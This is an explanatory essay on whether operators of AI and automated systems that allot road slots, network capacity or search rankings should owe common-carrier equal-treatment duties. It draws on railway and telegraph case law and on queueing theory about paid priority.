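# Equal-treatment duties for AI systems that control access to roads, networks and markets

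## What does it mean for an AI system to control access to something shared?

An AI system controls access to a shared resource when its output determines who may use the resource, in what order and on what terms. The resource may be a road junction, a communications line, the top of a search page or the computing capacity behind a chatbot. Whoever runs the system can favour some users over others. Railways, telegraph companies and telephone companies had the same power long before computers, and the law made many of them common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms without undue preference. Legislators, courts and scholars now dispute whether the operators of automated systems should have a similar duty.

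A mediator here means an AI or other automated system, together with its operator, that decides who gets access to a shared resource and in what order. Many mediators use no machine learning. The case for an equal-treatment duty rests on the power to put one user ahead of another, which a ten-line program can give its operator just as a large AI model can.

### Who waits when there is not enough room

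*An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, by the legal scholar Frischmann (2005), uses "infrastructure" to mean a resource that many people can share and that serves as an input to a wide variety of other activities. A road, for example, carries freight, commuters and people visiting relatives. Its capacity is finite but renews itself, so a lane that is full at eight in the morning can be empty and just as usable at midnight. An additional car slows the others only once traffic passes a certain point. Frischmann describes this congestion as variable demand on a system of finite capacity.

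A society can respond to congestion by building more capacity, letting everyone share the delay, or delaying some users to spare others, as when a city keeps big trucks off a highway at rush hour. An AI system that controls access makes this last choice, often many times a second.

In one design for junctions without traffic lights, a program called an intersection manager allots space and time to driverless cars. *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) traces this design to work by Dresner and Stone in 2008. An approaching car requests the slots it needs, and the manager simulates the car's path and checks it against the reservations it has already granted. It then sends back either a confirmation or a rejection, as *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014)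 labels the two messages. A rejected car has to try again.

Data packets, the small blocks into which computers divide a file or video for sending, meet a similar obstacle. When packets reach a busy router faster than the outgoing line can carry them, the router's software holds some back or discards them. The operator can set the software to send packets in order of arrival or to move some senders' packets ahead. Net neutrality is the rule that internet access providers must not block, slow or favour traffic based on source, content or payment. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (Abiteboul and Stoyanovich, 2018) explains that under this rule a provider may not throttle video from YouTube or let customers use Facebook free of charge outside their package.

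The third example is a seller of kettles on an online marketplace. The site can list every kettle, but only a few fit on the first screen. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a law on very large online platforms, defines ranking as the "relative prominence" that a service gives to goods or services. The definition applies even when the user receives a single result, as often happens with a voice assistant. A city can relieve scarcity on a road by adding a lane, and a network can do so by adding fibre, but a marketplace cannot invest its way out of this scarcity because only one product can rank first.

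### Three ways to favour a user

Suppose one company runs every managed junction in a city. It could publish a price for early slots and sell them to anyone who pays. This is a service tier, a level of service that anyone may buy at a published price. People who object to it usually do so on behalf of those who cannot afford the price, or because they expect the ordinary queue to get slower.

The company could instead sign an unpublished contract with one delivery firm, whose vans would then go first. Both arrangements are paid priority, meaning earlier or better service in a shared queue in return for payment, but under the unpublished contract rival firms have no offer to match. Private payments can also influence users without changing the queue. If a shopping centre pays the company to have its navigation assistant send drivers past the centre's entrance, the company is steering, which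 means directing users towards a business because the business pays the mediator or belongs to it. Competing shops lose customers, and drivers who believed they were on the best route take longer to arrive.

Or the company might own a fleet of robotaxis and let them through ahead of everyone else's. This is self-preferencing, in which a mediator favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. Publishing a price for priority is a weak remedy, because when the fleet pays its own parent, the money stays within the same business. The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington, recounted how American electricity companies that owned both transmission lines and power plants could refuse to carry a competitor's power, or carry it on worse terms than their own. In 1996 the federal energy regulator ordered them to give unaffiliated plants equal access to the lines.

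A rule against one of these practices can leave the others lawful. For example, the European Union's Digital Markets Act bans a gatekeeper from ranking its own products more favourably than rival ones, according to Bruegel (2022), a Brussels think tank. A gatekeeper is a firm that others must go through to reach customers or an essential input. The Act presumes that a service is an important gateway once it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union, but the firm must also pass tests of size and staying power. If the site where our seller offers kettles is a gatekeeper and also sells its own kettles, it may not favour them in its rankings, but the ban does not stop an outside manufacturer from buying a better position.

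Payment of that kind falls under an older law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019). Article 5, as reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation, requires platforms to disclose the main parameters that determine ranking, which can include payment by businesses. So the site may sell a high position to another manufacturer if its terms say so, but it may not give its own kettle the same position merely because the kettle is its own. Frontier Economics' *Preferential treatment in ranking* describes the result as two layers of regulation, with transparency rules for all platforms and a ban on self-preferencing for only the very large ones. The Act also requires gatekeepers to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions, so a secret deal with a single manufacturer would be much harder to defend than an advertised rate.

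### When a preference is undue

Equal treatment in this branch of law has never required one price for everybody, or free access. Frischmann considers infrastructure open when people can use it regardless of who they are or what they want it for, even if they have to pay a toll or buy a stamp. The American statute on communications carriers forbids "any undue or unreasonable preference or advantage" to a person, a class of persons or a locality (govinfo, *Discriminations and preferences*), but the preceding section allows different charges for day and night messages, and for press and government ones (OpenJurist, *47 USC 201*).

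An undue preference means treating one customer better than another in the same position without a reason the law accepts. Lawyers call customers in the same position "similarly situated", meaning that they are alike in the respects that affect the cost or risk of serving them, such as volume, time and place. A railway has a reason to charge less per tonne for a full trainload than for a single crate, but not to charge two shippers differently for identical trainloads because one is a friend of the chairman.

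The public electricity utility of Lincoln, Nebraska, owns about a tenth of the Laramie River Station facilities in eastern Wyoming. Two of its co-owners recover their costs from customers in the pricing zone where the facilities stand. When Lincoln sought to do the same, the federal regulator refused, and Lincoln complained of discrimination and lost. In *City of Lincoln v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Henderson (2024), writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that different treatment alone does not break the rules, and that discrimination is undue only where the parties are similarly situated and "there is no reason for the difference". The two co-owners served customers in that zone, had invested in order to serve them, and had handed control of their shares to the regional grid operator. Lincoln had done none of this, and its customers lived about 300 miles away. Henderson also noted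 that the regulator has "wide discretion" in deciding what is undue, so in practice much depends on who decides.

The test becomes awkward when two users differ only in what they offer to pay. If two identical cars reach a junction together and one user offers more, the offer changes neither the space that user's car takes up nor the time it needs. The two users are therefore similarly situated in the demands they place on the junction, and the one who goes first has received a preference. A defender of paid priority can answer that both users were offered priority and one declined. That seems a fair answer for a published tier, at least formally, but it fails for a private contract, because the second user was never offered one.

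### How this differs from civil-rights law

Most public argument about unfair algorithms concerns discrimination by race, sex or disability. Civil-rights law covers decisions that disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. The carrier's duty belongs to a separate body of law and requires the same terms for customers in the same commercial position, who may well be companies, which have no race or sex. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich make much the same distinction between fairness, which includes protection from bias against legally protected groups, and neutrality, the equitable treatment of services.

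In Spain, roads are public property, and everyone has an equal right to use them. Santos and colleagues report that courts and legal scholars still accept distinctions that have a reasonable and objective justification, such as reserving some of a town's streets for residents or closing a road to heavy vehicles at certain hours. Article 14 of the Spanish constitution separately forbids discrimination on grounds such as birth, race, sex and religion. The Spanish Supreme Court has held that charging some drivers a higher toll than others does not breach this article.

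A mediator can therefore pass one test and fail the other. A junction that favours one delivery firm under a secret contract may still treat every race and sex alike. Conversely, suppose a pick-up bay charges all robotaxis by the minute. A carrier's regulator might well approve the charge because it follows cost, but passengers who use wheelchairs take longer to board and would pay more, which disability law may forbid. The two tests also overlap. Santos and colleagues warn that the choices built into a junction's software could end up favouring vehicles from some neighbourhoods over others, and in many cities neighbourhood is closely tied to race and income.

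### What automation changes

Human gatekeepers, such as bribed dispatchers, have long played favourites too. Software changes the scale and visibility of favouritism, and it makes it possible to price access that previously had no price. In a passage that Frischmann quotes, the economists Cornes and Sandler praised the traffic light for coordinating drivers so well, but conceded that it may stop a motorist who is about to miss a vital meeting and let through one who has all day. They found it hard to imagine a market doing the job more efficiently with the technology of the 1990s. By 2012 Vasirani and Ossowski had simulated such a market. In their version of the reservation system, which Santos and colleagues examine, every request for a slot includes a bid.

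The idea of a published tier fits less well when each request is priced separately. In that design, each junction posts a minimum price that rises and falls with demand and has no upper limit, but the bids above it are sealed. A driver can therefore know the lowest price of entry at any moment without knowing how much they would have had to bid to go first.

When an AI system gives others better access, the people who lose out may not know it. Drivers stuck beside an express lane can see other cars passing them, but someone watching a slow video can't see whether other traffic is being favoured. Even specialists struggle to tell, because, as Abiteboul and Stoyanovich point out, measurements of network speed vary with location and with whatever else is using the line, and different measurements typically diverge. People reading a ranking can't see the list that would have appeared had nobody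 paid, and when an assistant recommends one plumber, the other plumbers have no list to inspect. Santos and colleagues would make junction operators keep records of bids and crossings for about five years so that auditors can reconstruct what happened, but this assumes that someone has a reason to check.

Automation can also apply one rule in many places, whereas a corrupt official at one crossing affects only that crossing. In the Vasirani and Ossowski design, each junction sets its own prices. Santos and colleagues object that this conflicts with the duty of Spanish public authorities to coordinate, and they call for a single manager for the whole Madrid road network. Better traffic flow is a good reason to want a single manager, but any preference in its software, deliberate or accidental, would apply at every managed junction in the city, and the drivers it disadvantaged could not avoid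 it by taking another route.

### Who would owe the duty

The obvious candidate for who controls access is the operator, the company that runs the queue or ranking and takes the money. The Digital Markets Act places its obligations on the firm that provides the service, and the order on electricity grids did the same.

When the resource is public, its owner also has a role in ensuring equal treatment. Santos and colleagues argue that if a Spanish authority hires a private concessionaire to build and run paid junctions, the authority must still set a maximum price and can require free passage where drivers have no other route. They add that a system's creators, owners and managers remain responsible for discrimination even when decisions are automated.

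Developers control access to something shared when many businesses depend on the same AI. A foundation model is a large general AI model on which other companies build products. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that such models may become infrastructure for much of the economy. Anyone shut out would then suffer badly, so they argue that governments have a case for requiring non-discriminatory access. They think this requirement would also stop a developer from favoring its own applications over those of businesses that build on its model.

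More than one of these candidates can apply at once. A city might own the road, a contractor might run the junctions, and the contractor's software might depend on a model rented from another company. The city can decide whether anyone may sell priority, but only the contractor knows who has paid for it. Neither has much power to stop the model's developer from giving a rival contractor faster service.

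## Where did the duty to serve everyone on equal terms come from?

English judges required innkeepers and carriers to serve everyone. The duty to charge everyone equally came much later, with the railways in the nineteenth century, and legislators still copy the wording Congress chose for it in 1887.

### Inns, ferries and the only wharf in the port

*Off the Rails* (Ray, 2024), a history of common carriage, begins with a case from 1348, in which a ferryman on the River Humber overloaded his boat and a customer's mare died. The customer had no sealed contract and could not allege violence, so under the rules of the time the king's court had no obvious reason to hear the claim, but the judge found against the ferryman. Later courts reasoned that people who offered a service to the public as a business had promised to do it carefully.

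Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, wrote that an innkeeper who "hangs out a sign" promises to admit every traveller and owes damages for turning one away without good reason. In 1694 a court held a carrier liable for refusing goods and likened the refusal to an innkeeper's. It is less clear why carriers in particular owed this duty. Ray finds many cases that assume it but none that gives a practical reason for it.

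The judges did give a reason for the duty on inns, which was that travellers are easy to exploit. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835) an innkeeper had refused a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. The judge answered that a traveller most needs a bed when it is late and the road is bad. An inn could still refuse travellers if it was full, and an American judge ruled in the same year that a steamboat's owners could exclude people who broke reasonable rules, or whose characters were "doubtful or dissolute or suspicious". The steamboat ruling left much to the owners' opinion of the passenger.

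Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice, approached the question through property. He wrote that a public ferry must run at due times, keep its boat in order and "take but reasonable toll". The owner of a private wharf could charge whatever customers would agree to. But if it was the only wharf in the port, or the only one the Crown had licensed, the charges had to be moderate because the wharf was "affected with a public interest".

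The King's Bench applied this idea to warehouses in *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810). The law let importers store wine before paying import duty on it, but in London they could do so only with the London Dock Company, which argued that it could set whatever rent it liked. Lord Ellenborough agreed that owners normally can, but held that an owner who takes the benefit of a monopoly must in return serve on reasonable terms. On Ray's reading, this duty would have lapsed if the Crown had licensed other warehouses, but the company could not escape it by turning wine away while importers had nowhere else to go.

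Neither Hale nor Ellenborough required the same price for everyone. Hale's test allowed a ferryman to charge one passenger a penny and the next twopence, provided twopence was a reasonable toll. In *ICC v. Baltimore & Ohio R. Co.* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court recalled that the common law had demanded little more of American railways than that they carry for all who applied, in the order their goods reached the station, at a reasonable charge. Of these duties, the one about order applies most closely to a junction or a router. The justices were less sure about price, because some lawyers had doubted whether a railway had to charge everyone the same, though most American authority held that it did.

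*The Heart of the Railroad Problem*, an early history of favouritism on American railways, presents impartiality as settled common law long before any statute. That is probably right about the American courts of the 1870s. Ray quotes a New Jersey court that in 1874 demanded "a perfect impartiality" of a railway because the state had granted its franchise for the benefit of the whole public. The older English authorities, however, support only the duty to serve at a reasonable price.

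### Chicago's grain elevators

Grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way to the Atlantic coast. Nearly all of it went through the elevators, huge steam-powered warehouses that lifted grain out of railway cars, stored it and poured it into ships. In 1874, nine firms controlled all fourteen elevators. The firms agreed on storage prices every year and published them in the newspapers in January.

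An Illinois law of 1871 capped the charge for storing grain at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. It also required each warehouse to publish its rates and apply them to grain from "any person or source". The firm Munn & Scott charged more than the cap and had no licence. A court fined it $100, and it appealed, arguing that the law deprived it of property without due process.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Illinois in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Waite quoted Hale and Ellenborough at length and wrote that the elevator firms stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took toll from all who passed. Waite borrowed the phrase from the firms' lawyers. Justice Field, in dissent, called the majority's principle "subversive of the rights of private property" and pointed out that the firm in the case had built its elevator with its own money on leased land.

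Ray agrees with Field about the history. On Ray's reading of the earlier cases, a business owed the duty because the state had given it something, such as a legal monopoly, public money or the power to take land, and the elevators had received nothing of the kind. This explanation fits *Allnutt* well but fits Hale less well. His rule also covered a wharf that had no rival simply because the port was new, which could happen without any royal favour. According to vLex's *Affected With a Public Interest*, Justice Bradley explained a year after *Munn* that the case had been about monopoly. On that view, Waite's language was broader than the decision required, and the elevators resembled Hale's wharf. The disagreement still matters for deciding which businesses count as carriers today.

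### Why railways paid some customers back

A railway had spent most of its money before the first train ran. Track and bridges cost much the same whether the wagons were full or empty, so almost any traffic that covered its own fuel and labour was worth having. A large shipper with a choice of lines could demand a discount in return for its traffic. To avoid giving everybody that discount, the railway charged the shipper the public rate and quietly paid part of it back later as a rebate.

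In 1872 a group of oil refiners that included Standard Oil's owners signed a contract with three railways through a firm called the South Improvement Company. The railways agreed to give the group rebates on its own oil and also to pay it part of what its competitors paid to ship theirs, a payment known as a drawback. Protests from the Pennsylvania oil fields stopped the contract before it took effect, but Standard Oil later obtained rebates through other agreements.

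Railways also favoured some places over others. Several lines often competed for a big town's freight while a small town had only one, so a short journey from the small town could cost more than a long one from the big town. One such case, *Wabash*, reached the Supreme Court in 1886. The railway had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and 25 cents from Gilman, 86 miles nearer. Illinois law forbade this, but the opinion on FindLaw shows that the dispute was over whether a state law could apply to a journey that ended in another state. The Court held that only Congress could regulate such journeys.

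The National Archives describes the state regulatory commissions as "ineffective, incompetent, and even corrupt". Farmers' organisations pressed for a federal law, a Senate committee held hearings in 1885, and Congress passed one in 1887. vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* counts more than 150 bills in the nearly twenty years before Congress acted.

### What the 1887 Act required

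The U.S. *Interstate Commerce Act* of 1887 applied to railways whose traffic crossed state lines. It kept the common-law requirement that all charges be reasonable and added a requirement to treat customers equally.

Section 2 barred a railway from charging one person more or less than another for "a like and contemporaneous service" in carrying the same kind of traffic under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The ban covered any special rate, rebate, drawback "or other device", so it would also cover a refund disguised as a consultancy fee.

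Section 3 forbade any undue or unreasonable preference for a person, a company, a place or a kind of traffic, "in any respect whatsoever". The phrase follows a British railway statute of 1854. It covers more than price, so the section could apply to a railway that charged two mills the same rate but, in a busy harvest, sent empty wagons to only one of them. The section also required railways to treat connecting lines equally, but it did not require them to open their own tracks or terminals to a competitor.

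Section 4 barred a railway from charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one that included it, if both were in the same direction on the same line and under substantially similar circumstances. The new Interstate Commerce Commission could grant exceptions.

Section 5 banned pooling, in which competing railways divide traffic or revenue. Section 6 required every railway to print its rates in large type, keep copies at every station and charge exactly those rates. A railway had to give ten days' notice of an increase but could cut a rate without notice if it posted the change immediately.

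Injured customers could claim full damages and their lawyer's fee. The Commission could not dismiss a complaint merely because the complainant had suffered no direct damage, which let a farmers' society complain on behalf of others. At first, however, the Commission could condemn an unreasonable rate but had no power to replace it.

### Two shippers of beer

In 1892 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad was carrying beer from Cincinnati to two Pittsburgh wholesalers, Bruening and Wolf, at 15 cents per hundred pounds. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wight v. United States* (1897) records how the railroad had won Bruening's business.

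Bruening's warehouse had its own siding on a competing line, which delivered to the door for the same 15 cents. The Baltimore and Ohio had no track to the warehouse, so Bruening's beer had to travel the last stretch by horse and cart. To match the competitor, the railway agreed to pay Bruening 3.5 cents per hundred pounds for this carting, which everyone accepted was the fair cost. Wolf had no siding on any line and received nothing, though the two warehouses were about equally far from the station. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Wolf's was 140 yards away in a straight line and Bruening's was 172.

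For a carload of 30,000 pounds, each wholesaler pays the railway $45. At the end of the month, Bruening collects $10.50 for the carting and Wolf collects nothing. If carting costs each of them $10.50, Bruening has spent $45 to bring the beer to his warehouse and Wolf has spent $55.50.

The railway official who had approved the arrangement argued that the two men were in different circumstances, because Bruening could have used the other line and Wolf could not. The Court rejected this argument and upheld the conviction. The test under section 2 was whether the carriage was similar, and the railway had carried the same beer between the same two stations for both men. If the defence had succeeded, a railway could have charged its highest prices to the customers who had no alternative. The decision was strict, since nobody disputed the railway's good faith and Bruening ended up no better off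 than he would have been on the competing line.

The railway could have competed lawfully by cutting the published rate for everyone, or by publishing a price for delivery to the door and offering it to Wolf as well.

Competition was a better defence under section 4. In *Wight*, the Court expressly left open whether the same words had a broader meaning in that section. Later in 1897, in a case about freight to Alabama, it decided that they did. Competition at the farther town could make the circumstances dissimilar, which excused most of the rates that section 4 was written to stop. Congress deleted the words about similar circumstances in 1910, as shown in the annotated text in Fetter's *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*.

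### What a carrier could still sell

The duty of equal treatment allowed companies to charge different prices for different services. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Call Publishing Company* (1901), two newspapers in Lincoln, Nebraska, received the same news agency's dispatches by telegraph. The *Call* paid $5 a month for each 100 words it received daily, while the *State Journal* paid $1.50.

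The telegraph company was partly justified in charging the two papers different prices, because their services differed in ways that affected its costs, and the jury heard evidence about day and night work. A first verdict for the *Call* was overturned on appeal because nobody had shown how much of the price gap was due to those differences. A second jury found that the differences didn't justify so large a gap, and the Supreme Court upheld its verdict. Justice Brewer wrote that there was "no cast iron line of uniformity", but that a difference in price must be based on a difference in service and bear some reasonable relation to the size of that difference.

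A railway could therefore charge more for a first-class seat or an express freight train, as long as it published the price and sold to anyone who paid. It could also sell the same seats more cheaply in bulk. The Baltimore and Ohio charged parties of ten or more two cents a mile each and single passengers three cents. The Interstate Commerce Commission called this unjust discrimination. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Baltimore & O. R. Co* (1890), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of Ohio disagreed, because the railway offered the party ticket to the public generally and the single fare was itself reasonable. The Supreme Court upheld the ticket in 1892.

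A published price can still be a hidden favour if only one customer qualifies for it. In *ICC v. Baltimore & Ohio R. Co.* (1912), a railway had one tariff for coal that other railways would burn as fuel and another for commercial coal going to the same place. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was an illegal preference, because the buyer's intended use of the coal does not change the work of moving it. The Court added that tariffs "are but forms of words" and that the Interstate Commerce Commission could look beyond their wording.

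### How the published tariff became the remedy

Rebates continued after 1887, partly because they were hard to prove. A prosecutor who relied on section 2 had to find another customer who had paid more for a like service at about the same time. The Elkins Act of 1903 made it an offence to carry even a single shipment below the published rate, so a prosecutor now needed only the tariff and evidence of what one customer had actually paid. The Act punished shippers who took rebates as well as the railways that gave them.

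The method does little about self-preferencing, as when a railway carries coal from its own mine. In 1906 Congress separately forbade railways to carry most goods they had mined or manufactured themselves, except for their own use. By then, American law permitted published service tiers, punished secret deals with outsiders, and kept railways out of many of their customers' trades.

Meanwhile, courts were applying the carrier's duty to telephone companies. A Delaware telephone company served Western Union but would not serve a competing telegraph company on the same terms, and argued that its patents entitled it to choose its customers. In *Delaware & A. Telegraph & Telephone Co. v. State of Delaware* (1892), the Circuit Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the company owed equal facilities to everyone in the classes it had undertaken to serve, regardless of its patents.

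Congress put telephone and telegraph companies under the railway commission in 1910 and moved them to a new Federal Communications Commission in 1934. Section 202(a) of that year's Communications Act combines the two railway provisions in one sentence, which bans both undue preference and unjust or unreasonable discrimination in charges, practices, facilities or services for "like communication service". In *"Open Access" to Monopoly Cable Platforms Versus "Direct Access"*, Katkin (2001) notes that these rules required most local telephone companies, but not cable companies, to sell basic transmission to internet providers without discrimination, a difference that contributed to the later dispute over broadband.

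### Segregation, cartels and the retreat of 1980

A railway could accept every passenger, charge them all the same fare and still put Black passengers in a worse carriage. In 1887 William Councill, a Black educator, bought a first-class ticket from Chattanooga to Atlanta, but white men forced him out of the first-class car and into another one. The new Interstate Commerce Commission told the railway to provide equal accommodation, but held that separating the races was not in itself undue prejudice under section 3 of the Interstate Commerce Act. The Supreme Court approved segregated trains nine years later, in *Plessy v. Ferguson*.

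Defenders of the Act point out that lawyers later used the same section against segregation. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that a railway had broken the Act when its conductor made Arthur Mitchell, a Black congressman with a first-class ticket, move to an inferior car. In 1950 the Court ruled against segregated tables in dining cars, and in 1955 the Commission ruled that segregated seating on interstate trains and buses was unlawful. This is a good defence of the wording, but it also means that the wording did little for Black passengers for decades, because the people who decided what was "undue" accepted segregation.

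Other critics hold that the regime protected the railways from competition. Competitors as well as customers could see published tariffs, and the Chicago elevator firms had printed their rates in the newspapers while fixing them together. Railways struggled to keep to an agreed price while each could undercut the others with secret rebates, so a ban on rebates helped them keep to it. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railway executives had wanted federal regulation for this reason. His best evidence is that the Pennsylvania Railroad helped to draft the Elkins Act. Congress later let the Commission set minimum rates, put trucking under its control and, in 1948, exempted collective rate-setting from antitrust law.

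The usual reply is that farmers and small shippers had also campaigned for the 1887 Act, which banned pooling and made it easier to cut prices than to raise them. The worst protection came from the minimum rates, the limits on new trucking firms and the antitrust exemption, none of which an equal-treatment duty requires. That seems right about trucking, but it does not fully answer the complaint about publishing prices. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission decided that filed tariffs were helping long-distance telephone companies coordinate their prices, and ordered most of them to stop filing. Section 202(a) still applied to those companies, so the duty can exist without filed tariffs, though customers then find it harder to learn what others pay.

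By the 1970s several large railways were bankrupt. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 deregulated most freight rates and allowed confidential contracts with individual shippers, much the kind of deal that the 1887 Act was meant to stop. Over the following decades average rates fell substantially after inflation, and traffic grew. The contracts don't fully explain this, because railways also merged, closed unprofitable lines and cut their workforces. Even so, the result counts against the view that individual bargains always harm customers as a whole.

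Defenders answer that by 1980 most shippers could send their goods by truck, an option a farmer near Gilman did not have in the 1880s. Congress also kept part of the old law. Railways must still provide service on reasonable request, and regulators can still review the rates of a railway that faces no effective competition. Shippers with only one railway and no practical alternative, many of them moving coal, grain or chemicals, have complained ever since that this review is too slow and expensive to use.

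## Does selling priority make those who do not pay worse off?

If capacity stays the same, selling priority in a queue makes the people who don't pay wait longer, because letting one person move ahead moves others back. By contrast, a railway that sold first-class seats at a published price took nothing from second-class passengers. People who don't pay for priority can still be better off if the operator compensates them, or if selling priority leads it to build capacity that it would not otherwise have built.

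### Kleinrock's conservation law

In *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, the computer scientist Kleinrock (1965) studied queues in which different classes of users share a server, such as a junction or a router. He multiplied each class's average wait by the share of the server's time that the class uses, and proved that the sum of these products is the same whichever class goes first. If all classes take equally long to serve on average, the average wait over all users is fixed too, so priority only moves waiting from some users to others.

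Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, gave a proof that needs only two neighbours in a queue. Suppose Ann is directly ahead of Bob and they swap places. Ann's wait grows by the time it takes to serve Bob, and Bob's shrinks by the time it takes to serve Ann. If each takes a minute to serve, Ann waits one minute longer and Bob waits one minute less. Any other reordering is a series of such swaps.

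If Ann's service takes three minutes and Bob's takes one, serving Bob first makes Ann wait one minute longer and Bob three minutes less. An operator can therefore shorten the average wait by serving quick jobs first, but this is a reason to sort users by length of service rather than by payment.

The law also assumes that the server never stands idle while someone is waiting, and that the order of service doesn't change who turns up. An express lane that stays empty between paying users breaks the first assumption and increases total waiting. Dijkstra pointed out that the law is not quite exact for several servers working side by side, so it is an approximation for a wide junction or a data centre.

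### A queue with one server

In a simple example, a server can handle one user a minute on average, and 0.8 users arrive each minute. Arrivals are random, and service times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary widely around their average. Paying users join the queue ahead of everyone who hasn't paid, but they don't interrupt a user whose service has begun (non-preemptive priority).

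Write λ for arrivals per minute, μ for capacity per minute and ρ = λ/μ for the share of time the server is busy. A new arrival first has to wait for whoever is already being served, which takes W₀ = λ/μ² minutes on average. If ρ₁ is the part of ρ that comes from paying users, the average waits before service are:

- without tiers: W₀ / (1 − ρ)
- for those who pay: W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)
- for everyone else: W₀ / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

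These are special cases of a formula in *Optimum Bribing for Queue Position* (Kleinrock, 1967). W₀ and ρ are both 0.8, so without tiers everyone waits 0.8/0.2 = 4 minutes. If a quarter of users pay, ρ₁ is 0.2, so the payers wait 0.8/0.8 = 1 minute and the others wait 0.8/(0.8 × 0.2) = 5 minutes. The average wait is still 4 minutes. The table gives the waits in minutes, first at this capacity and then with 10 percent more capacity.

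| Share who pay | Payers, capacity 1 | Others, capacity 1 | Payers, capacity 1.1 | Others, capacity 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.00 | – | 2.42 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.81 | 2.96 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 6.67 | 1.04 | 3.81 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 10.00 | 1.45 | 5.33 |
| All | 4.00 | – | 2.42 | – |

At capacity 1, non-payers always wait five times as long as payers, but the time they lose grows as more people buy priority. If a quarter of users pay, each non-payer waits one minute longer than they would without a priority tier, rising to six minutes longer if three quarters pay. If everyone pays, they all wait four minutes, the same as without the tier, but have also paid for priority.

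### When the exchange is worth making, and who keeps the gain

Shifting waiting from some users to others can still lower its total cost, because a minute costs some people more than others. Suppose a quarter of users lose $1 for every minute they wait and the rest lose 20 cents. Without tiers, the average wait is four minutes and costs $1.60 per user. If the users who lose $1 a minute go first, the average cost falls to $1.00. Each of them saves three minutes, worth $3, and each of the others waits one minute longer, which costs 20 cents.

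The price determines who keeps this gain. A hurried user deciding whether to buy priority compares one minute in the fast queue with five in the ordinary queue, because the old four-minute wait is no longer available. Once the other hurried users have bought priority, the operator can therefore charge almost $4 for a service that saves its buyers only $3 compared with the old queue. At $3.99, the payers are 99 cents worse off than before there were tiers, and the operator's revenue is larger than the whole gain. Payers can lose at a lower price too. The first buyer would cut their wait from 4 minutes to 0.8, so a price of $3.10 is low enough to get people buying but still leaves every payer 10 cents worse off in the end.

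In the extreme case, everybody loses the same $1 for each minute of waiting, so reordering the queue cannot create any value. If all the others have paid for priority, a user who has not paid waits 20 minutes on average. Each user would therefore pay up to $16 for priority, and all of them would still wait four minutes, as they did when the queue was free.

At a lower price, everyone could gain. If priority costs $1, each hurried user gains $2, and the revenue is more than enough to pay every non-payer 20 cents for the lost minute. But the operator has no reason to share this money unless someone requires it or users can go elsewhere, and a gatekeeper's users mostly can't.

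*Net neutrality and investment incentives* (Choi and Kim, 2010) finds a similar trap among companies. In its model, a monopoly internet provider sells a fast lane to one of two competing content companies, which earn money from advertising. The company that doesn't buy it never gains, and the buyer can gain only if it earns more than twice as much per request as its rival and the provider has less than half of the bargaining power. Otherwise, the two companies may compete for a fast lane that leaves both poorer.

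Choi and Kim also consider how a fast lane changes what people choose, which the simple queue leaves out. In their simulation, the favoured company's share of users rises from 50 to 69 percent, partly because some people settle for content they like less to get it sooner. When both companies earn the same per request and their users mind delay equally, this makes the tiered network slightly worse overall. It becomes better once the favoured company's users mind delay roughly one and a half times as much as the other's.

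### Bidding for a place in the queue

Kleinrock's 1967 paper replaces the two tiers with a continuous scale. Each arriving user hands a "bribe" to the queue's organiser before seeing how long the queue is, and goes in ahead of everyone who offered less. This closely resembles a junction that takes sealed bids. A user who offers x waits, on average:

W(x) = W₀ / [1 − ρ + ρB(x)]²

Here B(x) is the share of users who offer less than x. In the queue above, the highest bidder waits 0.8 minutes, a user in the middle waits 2.2 and the lowest bidder waits 20. Most users wait less than the original four minutes and might well call the scheme a success, but about 31 percent wait longer, some of them several times as long.

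Kleinrock proved that, for a given average payment, the total cost of waiting is lowest exactly when users who lose more per minute always offer more. This is the best argument for selling priority by auction, but it depends on measuring losses in money. Kleinrock expected bribes to rise with a customer's wealth as well as with dislike of waiting, so a rich person on the way to lunch may outbid a poor one who is late for a shift. In that case the auction may not even put users in the order the theorem requires.

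The formula also covers overload. If 1.25 users a minute arrive at a server that can handle one a minute, waits in an ordinary queue grow without limit for everyone. Under bidding, they grow without limit only for the fifth of users who bid least, and the rest still have a finite average wait. A long overload effectively shuts out the lowest bidders, which comes close to breaking the carrier's oldest duty, to serve all who apply.

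### Why a seller may worsen the cheap tier

So far the operator has served people as fast as it could, but it might have a reason not to. Some railways ran third-class carriages without roofs, although roofs would have cost them little. The French engineer Jules Dupuit argued in 1849 that companies did this to keep passengers who could afford second class from travelling in third, and that the discomfort of the poor was a by-product.

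The same reasoning applies to a queue. If the operator holds every non-payer back two extra minutes for no technical reason, the gap between the queues grows from four minutes to six, and the most a hurried user will pay rises from $4 to $6. Justice Brewer's test for telegraph prices, that a difference in price must rest on a difference in service, is little help here because the difference in service is real, even though the operator created it to charge for it.

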